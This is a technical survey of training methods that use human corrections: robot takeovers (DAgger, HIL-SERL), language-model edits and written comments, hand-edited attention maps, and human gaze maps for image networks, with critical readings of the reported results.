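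Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how badly such errors can compound. Suppose a policy errs in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the policy would make about Tε of them in T steps. In the worst case, a single mistake leaves it lost for the rest of the run, so a mistake at step t spoils T − t + 1 steps. For small ε, the expected total is then about

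$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon T^2$$

With a mistake rate of 1 in 1,000 and a run of 100 steps, that is about 5 mistakes instead of 0.1. The general bound, T²ε, is twice as high.

Their answer was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on demonstrations and then acts by itself. The expert gives the right action for each situation the learner got into, and the learner retrains on these answers together with all the earlier data. After enough rounds of this, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε′, where ε′ is the error rate of the best available policy on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion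 to T. If the mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. More laps by the human expert did not reduce the falls, because her laps were nearly all alike and never showed how to recover. With DAgger adding one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner that had only copied it often got stuck right up against one. DAgger added those situations to the training data, and the learner then got out of them.

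### One takeover, step by step

In the original DAgger, people provide labels while the learner stays in control, which is awkward because they have to steer a vehicle that isn't responding to them. In the human-gated version, HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when she thinks it necessary. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined such takeovers with reinforcement learning in a system called HIL-SERL.

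Before training, an operator takes around five minutes to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one, steering the robot by remote control. A classifier trained on these examples supplies the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

Suppose the robot is now pushing a memory card into a motherboard so hard that the card tilts in the gripper. The operator moves a 3D mouse, and her commands replace the policy's. She backs the card out, straightens it and lets go of the mouse, and the robot carries on.

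The system stores every moment of her takeover in both a small memory of demonstrations and a larger memory of the robot's own experience. The robot's actions before and after the takeover go only into the larger memory. Each training batch draws equally from both memories, so the robot trains on her few seconds of correction much more often than their length would suggest.

An update then adjusts the network's estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s, by reducing

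$$\bigl(Q(s,a) - [\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\,]\bigr)^2$$

where r is the reward received, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy shifts towards actions with a high Q, and the robot receives the new weights while it works. HG-DAgger would have trained the policy to copy the operator's movements. In HIL-SERL they are evidence of what leads to success, so the policy can drop a detour that she made and find a quicker way.

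### Results on real robots

Luo and colleagues tested HIL-SERL on tasks such as assembling a shelf, fitting a car dashboard and threading a timing belt over pulleys. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of supervised training on the real robot, and the belt took 6. Each single-task policy then succeeded in all of its 100 test trials. With the same number of practice runs and a comparable number of takeovers, HG-DAgger succeeded in 29 per cent of trials on the memory card task, 41 per cent on the dashboard and 2 per cent on the belt. The HIL-SERL policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation.

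The researchers tested what the corrections contributed by replacing them with 200 demonstrations. Success fell to 48 per cent on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task. It stayed at 100 per cent for flipping an object in a pan, so that task did not need corrections. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot learned none of these three tasks. After a perfect score in 100 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, and each policy had learned only one task in one laboratory set-up.

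Later systems start from a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, 2025) trained such a model on demonstrations, its own attempts and human takeovers. A second network estimated how far each moment was from success, and each recorded action was labelled "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" depending on whether it brought success enough closer. Every human correction was labelled positive. The model learned from all the data, and at run time the researchers prompted it with the positive label.

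Each of two rounds on assembling cardboard boxes used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers. The number of boxes finished per hour doubled, and about 90 per cent of attempts at folding and at labelling succeeded within the time limit. On espresso making and mixed laundry, the full method more than doubled the output per hour and roughly halved the failures. It is unclear how much takeovers contributed to these gains. On T-shirts and shorts, the researchers used no takeovers, and success still passed 90 per cent after one round.

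Plain DAgger can improve a large pretrained model. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), three rounds of it raised success at folding clothes from 58 per cent to 74, 82 and then 93. But in the same work, increasing the demonstrations from 30 to 120 hours raised success from 34 to 84 per cent, so extra demonstrations can help much more than they did in the racing game. Box folding was harder, and a robot in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) succeeded only 24 per cent of the time after ten hours of additional, more carefully standardised demonstrations. The researchers then collected takeovers in rounds of 1 to 1.5 hours and found them crucial for good performance.

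### From a written comment to new weights

A user's edit to a language model's output is the closest equivalent to a takeover. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two ways to train on edits. Developers can fine-tune the model to write the edited text, or they can treat the edited and original versions as a preferred and a rejected answer and apply direct preference optimisation. Training only on the edited text can teach the model to repeat flaws the user left in. A user in a hurry may fix one sentence and leave three poor ones, in which case the edit shows only that the new version is better than the old one.

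A comment takes an extra step, because someone or something has to turn it into a better answer. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, had the model do this itself. They gave a 6.1-billion-parameter model 30 attempts at each of 974 beginners' programming tasks, and it never succeeded on 321 of them. One was to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list, and the model's program sorted the list and added the first three. An annotator commented that the program needed to disregard negatives and zero.

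A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 44 examples of human repairs, then revised the programs using the comments. For the list task, a correct revision needs only one more line, to remove every number that isn't above zero. The researchers kept only revisions that passed the task's tests, and 78 of the 128 tasks had at least one. They fine-tuned the original model on these 78 programs, giving it the task description but not the comment, so that it would write a correct program on the first try.

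On 100 other tasks, the share of programs that were right at the first attempt rose from 26 to 36 per cent. Fine-tuning on repairs written by people gave 33 per cent, and fine-tuning on the dataset's own reference solutions gave only 22. With so few test tasks, the difference between 36 and 33 could easily be due to chance. The reference solutions may have done worse because they looked less like the code this model tends to write. The revisions started from the model's own mistakes, which is also DAgger's advantage over demonstrations.

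Comments also had to be relevant. Before any fine-tuning, the model repaired 13.8 per cent of programs within ten attempts when given the comment on that program, and 4 per cent when given a comment on a different one.

A newer technique, *self-distillation*, needs no separate file of revisions. The model processes a question twice, once alone and once with a comment on its earlier attempt. Training then moves the probabilities it gives each word without the comment towards those it gives with the comment. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared different kinds of comment. Training with criticism of individual reasoning steps led to scores 5.27 points higher than training with a correct solution, and 16.11 points higher than a standard reinforcement learning method. A worked solution differs from the model's own in wording and approach, so it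 pushes the model to change even its correct steps, whereas criticism of a step mostly changes the words where the reasoning failed. Another language model wrote the criticism, so the study tested which form of comment works better but not whether people would write such comments.

Comments can also train a reward model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a cheaper grader learned as much from the written remarks of an expert grader, again a program, as from those remarks combined with the expert's deliberation and score.

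### What a rating, a correction and a comment tell the learner

The program for adding up the three lowest positive numbers shows how the signals differ. A rating of "wrong" makes that program less probable but doesn't identify the faulty line or what should replace it. Even a choice between two programs carries at most one bit of information. A correction supplies the missing line, but the model must still infer which other programs need a similar change. The comment gives the reason for the correction, which applies to any task about positive numbers, but it is useless to a model that can't translate it into code.

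These kinds of feedback also require different abilities from the person. She must be able to do the task herself to take over and to diagnose the fault to comment on it, but she needs neither ability to give a rating. A learner that copies her corrections also inherits her level of skill. Even a good correction contains accidental detail. *BEE* (2026) found that people corrected a robot consistently in some dimensions of movement and variably in others. It kept the policy close to the human where the corrections agreed and gave the policy more freedom where they did not.

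Ratings and comments can complement each other. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, collected both for 5,000 summaries of online posts. Judges preferred a model's summary to a human-written one 31.3 per cent of the time when the model was fine-tuned on comment-based revisions, and 28.9 per cent of the time when it was fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The first figure rose to 50.8 per cent when a reward model trained on comparisons picked the best of 64 outputs from the comment-trained model. Some of that gain comes from the extra computing needed to generate 64 summaries for every one used.

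### Where corrections fall short

Takeovers require someone to watch the robot. In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator supervised all 1,009 practice runs. Human and robot together completed 98 per cent of the tasks, so the supervised time was still productive. The need for help can fall quickly. On one task in *Recova* (2026), drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight runs in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth.

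When the expert takes over also matters. In a simulated drawer-opening task in *TimelyDAgger* (2026), training on the same amount of expert data gave 42 per cent success if the expert took over immediately and 78 per cent if it waited until step 80. An immediate takeover is little more than another demonstration, since the learner has had no time to go wrong. But waiting adds more of the robot's bad actions to the training data. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning robot, therefore gave human corrections the highest weight in training and reduced the weight of the robot's own actions to zero over the five seconds before each takeover.

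Training only on the corrected stretches of a run can work less well than training on the whole run. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), average progress through two tasks reached 79.77 per cent after two rounds of training on complete corrected runs, compared with 69.77 per cent for the corrected stretches alone.

People's corrections also vary in quality. According to *ROVE* (2026), humanoid robots are so hard to control remotely that a policy treating takeovers as expert behaviour can learn the operator's hesitation and mistakes. Reinforcement learning is less prone to this, but Luo and colleagues warn against long takeovers that end in success, because the network then overestimates how promising the situation was. Amin and colleagues found that even experts could not guarantee consistent corrections or improve subtle qualities such as speed, and relied on the robot's own practice for those.

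Written comments fail when the model cannot carry them out. Scheurer and colleagues asked models to delete particular words from a sentence. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, did so exactly in 38.5 per cent of cases, and one with 6.7 billion did so in 8.2 per cent. Even the best revisions of the summaries included the comment's main point only 57.4 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues found that revisions failed more often when a comment covered several bugs. These models date from 2022 or earlier, and current ones follow instructions far better, so the exact figures are out of date.

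Better models do not help when the person doesn't know what the learner should have done. DAgger's guarantee compares the learner with the expert, so a learner can meet it and still perform badly if the expert is poor. One of HIL-SERL's tasks was to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, which moves too fast and unpredictably for live correction to be practical. The robot started from 30 demonstrations and then learned by trial and error, which was possible because a camera could detect whether the block had come out and the tower was still standing. Tests likewise showed whether the programs worked. The summaries had no such test, and a language model judged whether each revision had followed the comment. A revision that faithfully followed a mistaken comment would still pass.

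## Editing a network's attention map by hand

Mitsuhara and colleagues let people correct a network's attention map by hand. In one example, their network classified a photograph of a Dalmatian with a football as "soccer ball". The label alone doesn't indicate that the network was weighting the wrong object, so a person views the attention map laid over the photograph, erases the highlight on the ball and paints one over the dog. Training then pushes the network towards the corrected map.

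### The attention branch network

The method needs a network whose prediction depends on its attention map. Fukui and colleagues build one by splitting an ordinary image classifier in two. The first part, the *feature extractor*, turns the image into feature maps, and the second, the *perception branch*, turns feature maps into the final class probabilities.

They insert an *attention branch* between the two. It takes the same feature maps and produces one map for each class. The branch makes its own prediction from the average of each class's map, so it can be trained with the ordinary labels. A further layer merges the class maps into the attention map, a single grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that a person can easily read and edit. An earlier network trained on people's ClickMe maps had a separate attention map for every feature channel, which Mitsuhara's group considered too difficult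 to edit.

Fukui and colleagues tried two ways of applying the map M to the features g:

$$g' = M \cdot g \qquad\text{or}\qquad g' = (1+M)\cdot g$$

If a feature has the value 5, the first formula turns it into 0 where M is 0 and leaves it at 5 where M is 1. The second formula leaves it at 5 where M is 0 and doubles it to 10 where M is 1. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the second formula gave fewer errors in four of the five networks they compared, and they made it the default for classification. Mitsuhara and colleagues don't restate the formula, but *Learning from AI* (Hattori, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the same university, uses 1 + M for edited maps.

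Erasing a highlight therefore does not remove the region's features. If a radiologist erased the highlight over the metal token in an X-ray, the token's features would still reach the perception branch at their original strength. At most, an edit can double the weight of one region's features relative to another's, compared with using no map.

### From an edited map to new weights

The procedure starts with an attention branch network already trained on labeled images. The researchers run it on its training images and collect the attention maps for the images it gets wrong. Each map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which they enlarge to the photograph's 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. In their editing tool, people drag the mouse to add or remove attention and can watch the network's top three answers change. The edited map is then shrunk back to 14 by 14 cells.

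Fine-tuning adds a term for the distance between the edited map M′ and the map M that the network produces:

$$L = L_{\text{att}} + L_{\text{per}} + \gamma\,\lVert M' - M\rVert_2$$

The first two terms are the cross-entropy losses of the attention branch and the perception branch. To get the distance, one squares the difference in each cell, adds up the squares and takes the root. Suppose a map had only four cells, with a ball at the top left and a dog at the bottom right:

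$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1\\ 0.2 & 0.3\end{pmatrix} \qquad M' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.1\\ 0.2 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

The person has lowered the ball's cell by 0.8 and raised the dog's by 0.6. The distance between the network's map and the edited one is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1, so the map term equals γ. Gradient descent lowers the ball's cell and raises the dog's, and once the network's map has moved halfway to the edited one, the distance is 0.5.

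The real map has 196 cells. If each is off by 0.3, the distance is 0.3 × √196 = 4.2. The cross-entropy loss is only about 1.6 when the network gives the right class a probability of 0.2. The map term therefore needs scaling down, but Mitsuhara and colleagues don't report the value of γ they used.

With the feature extractor frozen, the distance between the maps depends only on the weights of the attention branch. The perception branch gets no gradient from this distance. It still learns from the labels alone, though the features it receives are now weighted differently, and the loss does not require it to base its answer on the dog.

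### Correcting the map at prediction time

Before training on any edited maps, Mitsuhara and colleagues checked whether correcting a map would change the network's answer. They used ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 categories. They took 1,000 validation photographs that a 152-layer network had misclassified, edited their attention maps by hand, and ran the perception branch again with the same weights.

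Editing the attention maps corrected the network's first answer for 168 of the 1,000 images. This lowered the top-1 error, the share of images for which the first answer is wrong, from 100 to 83.2 per cent. The right answer was among the network's top five for 810 of the images before editing and 842 after.

Some of the remaining errors may have had little to do with where the network attended, since a network can attend to the right dog and still name the wrong breed. In other cases the edit may have been too weak, because it leaves the unwanted object's features in place. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

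Even the 168 successes are hard to interpret. The editors knew the correct label, which nobody would know for a new photograph. Because the network had misclassified every image before the edits, changing the maps could not raise the top-1 error, and the researchers did not try arbitrary edits for comparison. They also did not edit the maps of correctly classified images to see how many would become misclassified.

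### Fine-tuning on 30,917 edited maps

For the training experiment, 43 people edited 30,917 maps, an average of 719 each. The maps came from the 100 ImageNet categories on which the network did worst. The researchers fine-tuned on all 100 categories and, separately, on ten of them chosen at random. They used ResNets, a standard family of image networks named after their number of layers. The largest also had a module that weights feature channels.

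| Categories | Network | Error before (%) | Error after (%) | Fewer mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ResNet18 | 8.40 | 6.20 | 11 in 500 |
| 10 | ResNet34 | 7.60 | 7.40 | 1 in 500 |
| 10 | ResNet50 | 11.20 | 10.80 | 2 in 500 |
| 100 | ResNet152 | 31.16 | 30.88 | 14 in 5,000 |

The last column is based on the assumption that the test images came from ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images per category. If so, the largest improvement, ResNet18's drop of 2.2 points, comes from 11 photographs, and the other two networks improved by only one or two photographs. The test on 100 categories is more reliable because it has ten times as many images, and there more than 30,000 edits produced a gain of only 0.28 points.

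### Birds and retinas

In their other two experiments, Mitsuhara and colleagues built the target maps from existing human annotations, so nobody had to edit the network's own maps. For 200 bird species, they used the circular patches that players had uncovered in the "Bubbles" game run by Deng's group. The maps had high values where many players' patches overlapped.

The caption of their table of bird results calls the figures "errors", which would mean that the human maps made every network worse. The figures must be accuracies, because the top-5 values are higher than the top-1 values. A top-5 error can never exceed a top-1 error, since a right first answer is also a right answer within the top five. In 2021, Iwayoshi, Mitsuhara and colleagues, in *Attention Mining Branch for Optimizing Attention Map*, reprinted the ResNet50 figures as accuracies. The top-1 results are as follows:

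| Network | From scratch, before → after (%) | Pretrained on ImageNet, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 32.38 → 36.96 | 63.57 → 64.72 |
| ResNet34 | 30.99 → 38.15 | 68.25 → 69.27 |
| ResNet50 | 31.68 → 37.42 | 71.68 → 72.07 |

Human maps raised accuracy by 4.6 to 7.2 points when the networks trained only on the small bird collection, but by 0.4 to 1.2 points when they had first trained on ImageNet. A likely reason is that it is hard for a network to learn which parts of a picture matter from few examples, and pretraining gives much of the same help as the maps. Pretraining alone raised ResNet50's accuracy by 40 points. Since developers would normally start from a pretrained network, the smaller gains better indicate how much the maps would help in practice.

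The third collection held 201 photographs of retinas, 81 of them with signs of diabetic eye disease. The researchers used doctors' outlines of the diseased areas as the target maps. They used five-fold cross-validation, training five times and testing each time on a different fifth of the images. Accuracy rose from 93.11 to 96.78 per cent for AlexNet, an older and smaller network, and from 97.22 to 99.17 per cent for ResNet50. ResNet18 gained 1.55 points and ResNet34 only 0.35. ResNet50's gain amounts to about four photographs and ResNet34's to less than one. On the same collection, Hattori and colleagues later reported 94.44 per cent without expert maps and 97.22 per cent with them, which only matched ResNet50's earlier score without them.

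Mitsuhara and colleagues also tested the maps. An *insertion* test starts with the image hidden, reveals the most highlighted areas first and measures how quickly the class score rises. A *deletion* test removes those areas first and measures how quickly the score falls. For ResNet50 on the retinas, fine-tuning improved both results, raising the insertion score from 0.6524 to 0.8923 and lowering the deletion score from 0.3844 to 0.3102. This is some evidence that the maps are faithful, since the network's output came to depend more on the areas they highlighted. It is more informative than the maps' closer match to the doctors' outlines, because the training directly rewarded that match. However, Grad-CAM maps did slightly better on the deletion test, at 0.2854, and both tests share occlusion's problem with unusual inputs.

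None of these experiments included a distribution shift, so a network that still relied on a shortcut could have scored just as well.

### How much of the gain comes from the maps

Fine-tuning also gives a network extra training, and on ImageNet this training concentrated on images the network had got wrong. Isolating the maps' contribution would require fine-tuning a second copy for equally long on the same images without the map term, and ideally a third with meaningless maps. Mitsuhara and colleagues report neither control. They compare the fine-tuned network with the ordinary network and with the attention branch network before fine-tuning.

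Iwayoshi and colleagues come closest to filling the gap. To avoid the labour of manual editing, they had the network correct its maps automatically. Their method hides whatever the map highlights and penalises the network if it can still recognise the bird from the rest of the image, so the map has to cover everything that identifies the bird. After 300 further passes through the training data with this penalty, the accuracy of a ResNet50 without pretraining rose from 31.68 to 33.53 per cent on birds, compared with 37.42 per cent for the human maps.

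The automatic method did worse than training with human maps, which suggests that the human maps helped beyond the effect of extra training. The comparison is loose, though, because the two methods use different losses and Iwayoshi and colleagues took the figure for human maps from the earlier experiments.

An experiment with video gives some reason for caution in the other direction. Noguchi, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Human Knowledge into Spatio-Temproal Attention Branch Network in Video Recognition*, judged that editing a map for every frame would be too much work. Their network also gives each frame a single importance weight, so they edited those weights instead, sorting the frames into three levels. They edited 2,396 misclassified training videos in eight action classes, 1.5 per cent of the total, and fine-tuned the branches much as Mitsuhara's group had done.

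Accuracy on the eight edited classes rose from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent. It also rose on the unedited classes, from 59.8 to 61.7 per cent. Noguchi and colleagues count this second gain as a further benefit of the method, and learning to pick out the important frames of one action may well help with another. But extra training could also have produced the gain in the unedited classes, and if so, it probably explains part of the gain in the edited ones.

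### Later uses and transformers

Hattori and colleagues used an attention branch network to teach people. They divided 36 people with no knowledge of eye disease into three groups, gave each group 30 minutes to learn from retinal photographs, and then tested everyone on 60 more. The first group saw only photographs and labels, and scored 77.78 per cent on average. After a wrong diagnosis, the second group edited the attention map of an ordinarily trained network until the network gave the right answer. This group scored 69.86 per cent. The third group did the same with a network trained on expert maps, and scored 79.44 per cent.

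The expert-trained network's advantage over plain labels is one photograph in 60. The gap between the two networks is much wider, and some people in the second group complained that marking suspected disease did not improve the network's assessment. This suggests that training on expert maps had changed how the network responded to different regions, not just the map it displayed.

*Object-ABN* (Nitta, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2022) takes its target maps from a program that outlines objects. This removes the manual work, but also the human judgement about which parts of the image matter. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) presents DeepFuse, an interface with a panel meant to make corrections easier to draw. One test user pointed out that people just starting to explore a model may not yet have criteria for good attention.

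All these networks are convolutional, but many newer image models are *transformers*. A transformer cuts the image into patches, and in every layer each patch takes in information from the others according to a set of attention weights. There are therefore many sets of weights and no single map for a person to edit. The weights are also hard to change one at a time, because the softmax function makes each set add up to 1, so raising one weight lowers the rest.

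*Performance Evaluation of DINO with Attention Modification Mechanism Introduced by Sigmoid Attention* (Matsumoto, Ozawa and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way round the second problem for DINO, a transformer that learns from unlabelled images. Before the softmax, the sigmoid function converts each raw attention score into a number between 0 and 1, which a person can edit independently of the others. The inverse function then converts the numbers back, so the network behaves exactly as before wherever nobody has made a change. The edited attention also serves as training data for fine-tuning, which makes this a close transformer counterpart to Mitsuhara's method. This early test of the idea covered three ImageNet classes and was published as a technical report without peer review.

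*TAB* (2024) adds an attention bottleneck to a transformer that describes the differences between two pictures. Users can edit the bottleneck's attention map at prediction time, and correcting it helps the model describe the changes more accurately. For pairs with no difference, users can set the whole map to zero.

The fine-tuning step also works in a transformer when the target maps come from another source. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) combines the attention weights from all the layers into one map and trains it to match where people looked in 10,000 photographs. It freezes the final classifying layers, which Mitsuhara's group had left free to adapt to the new maps, and updates only the self-attention layers, about a third of the weights. A second loss term keeps the network's internal summary of each image close to its original form.

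## Training networks to look where people look

Mitsuhara's group asked people to correct a network's attention map. Researchers can also record where people look while answering a question, naming an object or steering a robot, then train a network to favour the same places. Nobody has to inspect a network's mistakes first, so the recordings can cover hundreds of thousands of images. But they also capture habits of human vision that a network may not need.

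### How researchers record attention

An eye tracker records where a person's eyes point, many times a second, including the order and timing of her *fixations*, the places where her eyes briefly rest. She doesn't have to do anything beyond the task itself. However, the tracker misses what she notices away from the point of fixation. Eye tracking also needs special hardware, so large collections of attention data are usually gathered with a mouse.

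In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed people a blurred photograph with a question about it and let them sharpen parts of it by rubbing with the mouse. In one version, people had to find the answer themselves, and they often stopped too early. Someone asked how many players were visible might sharpen two, answer "two" and miss the third. In a second version, people saw the correct answer and had to sharpen just enough for someone else to work it out. In a third, they also saw the original, unblurred photograph.

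The researchers then showed new people the partly sharpened pictures. These people answered 75.2 per cent of the questions correctly with pictures from the first version, 78.7 per cent with the second and 71.2 per cent with the third. With the full photographs, they scored 80.0 per cent. Das and colleagues chose the second version. Its maps show which parts of a picture someone who knows the answer thinks are enough to find it. These can differ from the parts that person would look at while still searching.

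Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, used an online game called ClickMe. A player saw a photograph with the name of the object and painted over the most informative parts. The game showed a network only the painted parts, and the player earned points if the network recognised the object within seven seconds. The game drew 1,235 players, who made 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs. In photographs of animals, players nearly always painted the face.

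Players largely agreed with each other. *Rank correlation* measures how similarly two maps order the parts of a picture, from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (unrelated orders) to 1 (the same order). It averaged 0.58 for two players' maps of the same picture and 0.18 for maps of different pictures.

The task people are doing during recording also matters. Linsley and colleagues flashed partly hidden pictures at 120 people and asked them whether each showed an animal. When the researchers used ClickMe maps to choose which pixels to reveal, accuracy reached its ceiling with 6 per cent of the pixels visible. When they used maps of how people moved a mouse over pictures without a task, accuracy did not reach its ceiling until the whole picture was visible.

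People can also outline a region, as the doctors did with diseased areas in retinas. An outline records a person's considered judgement but not the search that led to it, and everything inside it usually counts as equally important. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reused outlines of everyday objects that annotators had drawn for another purpose, so the outline of a whole person served as the evidence for the word "man".

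### Comparing networks with people

Das and colleagues collected maps for nearly 60,000 pairs of images and questions. They compared some of these with the attention maps of two leading networks for *visual question answering*, the task of answering a written question about a picture. Nobody had trained the networks on where to look. The networks' maps had rank correlations of 0.25 to 0.26 with the human maps, while people's maps had a correlation of 0.62 with each other. A program that predicts where people look when they have no question to answer reached a correlation of 0.50 with the human maps, about twice that of the networks.

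Much of this agreement comes from a shared preference for the middle of the picture. A map that just highlights the centre has a correlation of 0.46 with the human maps. When Das and colleagues repeated the comparison using only human maps that did not favour the centre, the correlation fell to −0.06 for the free-viewing program and to between 0.04 and 0.11 for the networks. They found it promising that the networks now beat the program, but all these correlations are close to zero. The selection somewhat exaggerates the drop, because it counts against any network that attends to the centre at all.

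Das and colleagues point out that many different regions can be enough to answer the same question, so a poor match doesn't prove that a network used bad evidence. To find out whether networks would do better if they looked where people look, researchers had to train them to do so.

### Matching an internal attention map

Linsley and colleagues inserted an attention module called GALA into six layers of a ResNet-50. The module multiplies the features by a mask that varies with both position and feature channel. To compare it with a person's map, they reduced the mask to one number per position, which gives a grid A of 14 by 14 cells. They then added a distance to the classification loss at each layer l:

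$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{l} \left\lVert \frac{R_l}{\lVert R_l\rVert} - \frac{A_l}{\lVert A_l\rVert} \right\rVert$$

R is the ClickMe map, shrunk to the same grid. Because the formula divides each map by its own overall magnitude, only the pattern counts. The loss that Mitsuhara's group used, by contrast, penalizes a map with the right pattern if it is too faint.

The experiment also included a control that Mitsuhara's group lacked: the same network trained on the same images without human maps. All the networks below were trained from scratch on the same set of about 329,000 photograph-and-map pairs, whether or not they used the maps. The last column gives their agreement with people's maps as a percentage of the agreement between two people.

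| Network | Error (%) | Match with human maps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 without attention | 63.68 | 43.61 |
| With GALA, no human maps | 53.90 | 64.21 |
| With GALA, boxes drawn round the human maps | 58.14 | 76.42 |
| With GALA, full human maps | 49.29 | 88.56 |

The full maps reduced the error by 4.6 points. Using a plain box around each map instead increased the error by 4.2 points compared with using no maps, even though the network's attention became more like people's. The details of the maps therefore mattered, and attention that better matches people's doesn't guarantee better answers.

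The gain was smaller with more data. When Linsley and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet, with maps for only about 16 per cent of the photographs, the error fell from 27.28 to 26.17 per cent, or about one fewer mistake per 90 photographs. Boxes made almost no difference. They also found a trade-off between learning features like those people use and learning the best features for the task, and they chose λ by experiment to improve both accuracy and the match with people. They tested accuracy on the same kind of photographs they had used for training, so the tests could not show whether the maps had made the network less dependent on shortcuts.

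### Ranking regions as people do

Selvaraju and colleagues tested human maps under distribution shift. Networks for visual question answering often rely on the question alone. They may answer "yellow" when asked the colour of bananas that are green in the picture. A dataset called VQA-CP exposes this by rearranging the data so that the common answers differ between training and test. The usual answer to "What sport ..." might be "tennis" in the training questions and "volleyball" in the test questions. The researchers' network scored 62.85 per cent on the standard dataset but only 39.49 per cent on VQA-CP.

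Their method, HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning), works on boxes that an object detector has drawn on the picture. It gives each box k a human importance, calculated from the maps that Das and colleagues had collected:

$$s_k = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}}$$

E_in is the average value of the human map inside the box, and E_out is the average outside it. Averages of 0.6 and 0.2 give an importance of 0.75. The network's own importance for a box, α, is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the box's features. HINT uses the correct answer even when the network scores another answer higher, because no one has recorded where people would look to reach a wrong answer.

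Since the two kinds of importance are on different scales, HINT only compares their order:

$$L_{\text{HINT}} = \sum_{(r',\,r)\,\in\, S} \lvert \alpha_{r'} - \alpha_{r} \rvert + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

S contains every pair of boxes that the network ranks in the opposite order from people, and r is the box in each pair that people rank higher. Suppose people consider the bananas more important than the stall behind them, but the network gives the bananas 0.2 and the stall 0.5. That pair adds 0.3 to the loss. Gradient descent narrows the gap, and the pair drops out of the sum once the bananas score higher than the stall. Because α is a gradient, training has to take the gradient of a gradient. The resulting update can change every layer that affects the answer.

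For comparison, Selvaraju and colleagues applied the same ranking loss to the network's attention weights. Human maps were available for only about 6 per cent of the training data.

| Training | Standard dataset (%) | VQA-CP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 62.85 | 39.49 |
| Ranking loss on attention | 63.24 | 39.37 |
| Ranking loss on gradients (HINT) | 63.38 | 46.73 |

Training the attention weights helped slightly on familiar data and not at all under the shift. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that the layers after the attention step can still base their answer on the question instead of on what attention selects. They checked this by occluding one box at a time and measuring the change in the score, which had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the attention weights and 0.48 with the gradients. The gains that Linsley's group found with ClickMe are therefore weak evidence that the network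 relies less on shortcuts, since supervised attention can raise accuracy on familiar pictures without removing them.

It is less certain that HINT worked by making the network look at the right things. Nearly all the improvement came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45.21 to 67.27 per cent. Accuracy fell slightly on questions with numerical answers and rose by only 2.9 points on the rest. Since 45 per cent is worse than tossing a coin, anything that disrupted a learned habit of giving one of the two answers could have produced a large gain. Other researchers later got similar gains by training on irrelevant regions. The trained network's ranking of the boxes also had a correlation of only 0.18 with people's, up from −0.09.

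### Matching class activation maps

Training can also target the *class activation map*, which shows how much the features at each position add to a class's score. In networks that average their final features across positions and then weight them, a class's score is the average of its map plus a constant. The map is therefore tied to the network's answer more directly than an attention map is.

*CYBORG* (2021) used such maps to train detectors of computer-generated faces. The training set contained 919 real and 902 synthetic faces, together with maps of what people considered important. The loss gives equal weight to classification and to the match with the human map, and the control used the same faces with only the classification part. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, report that this kind of training has improved the detection of fakes from unfamiliar sources.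 They write the loss as

$$L = -a \log p(y) + b \,\text{MSE}(h, t)$$

where p(y) is the probability of the correct class, h is the human map, t is the activation map for the correct class, and MSE is the average squared difference between them.

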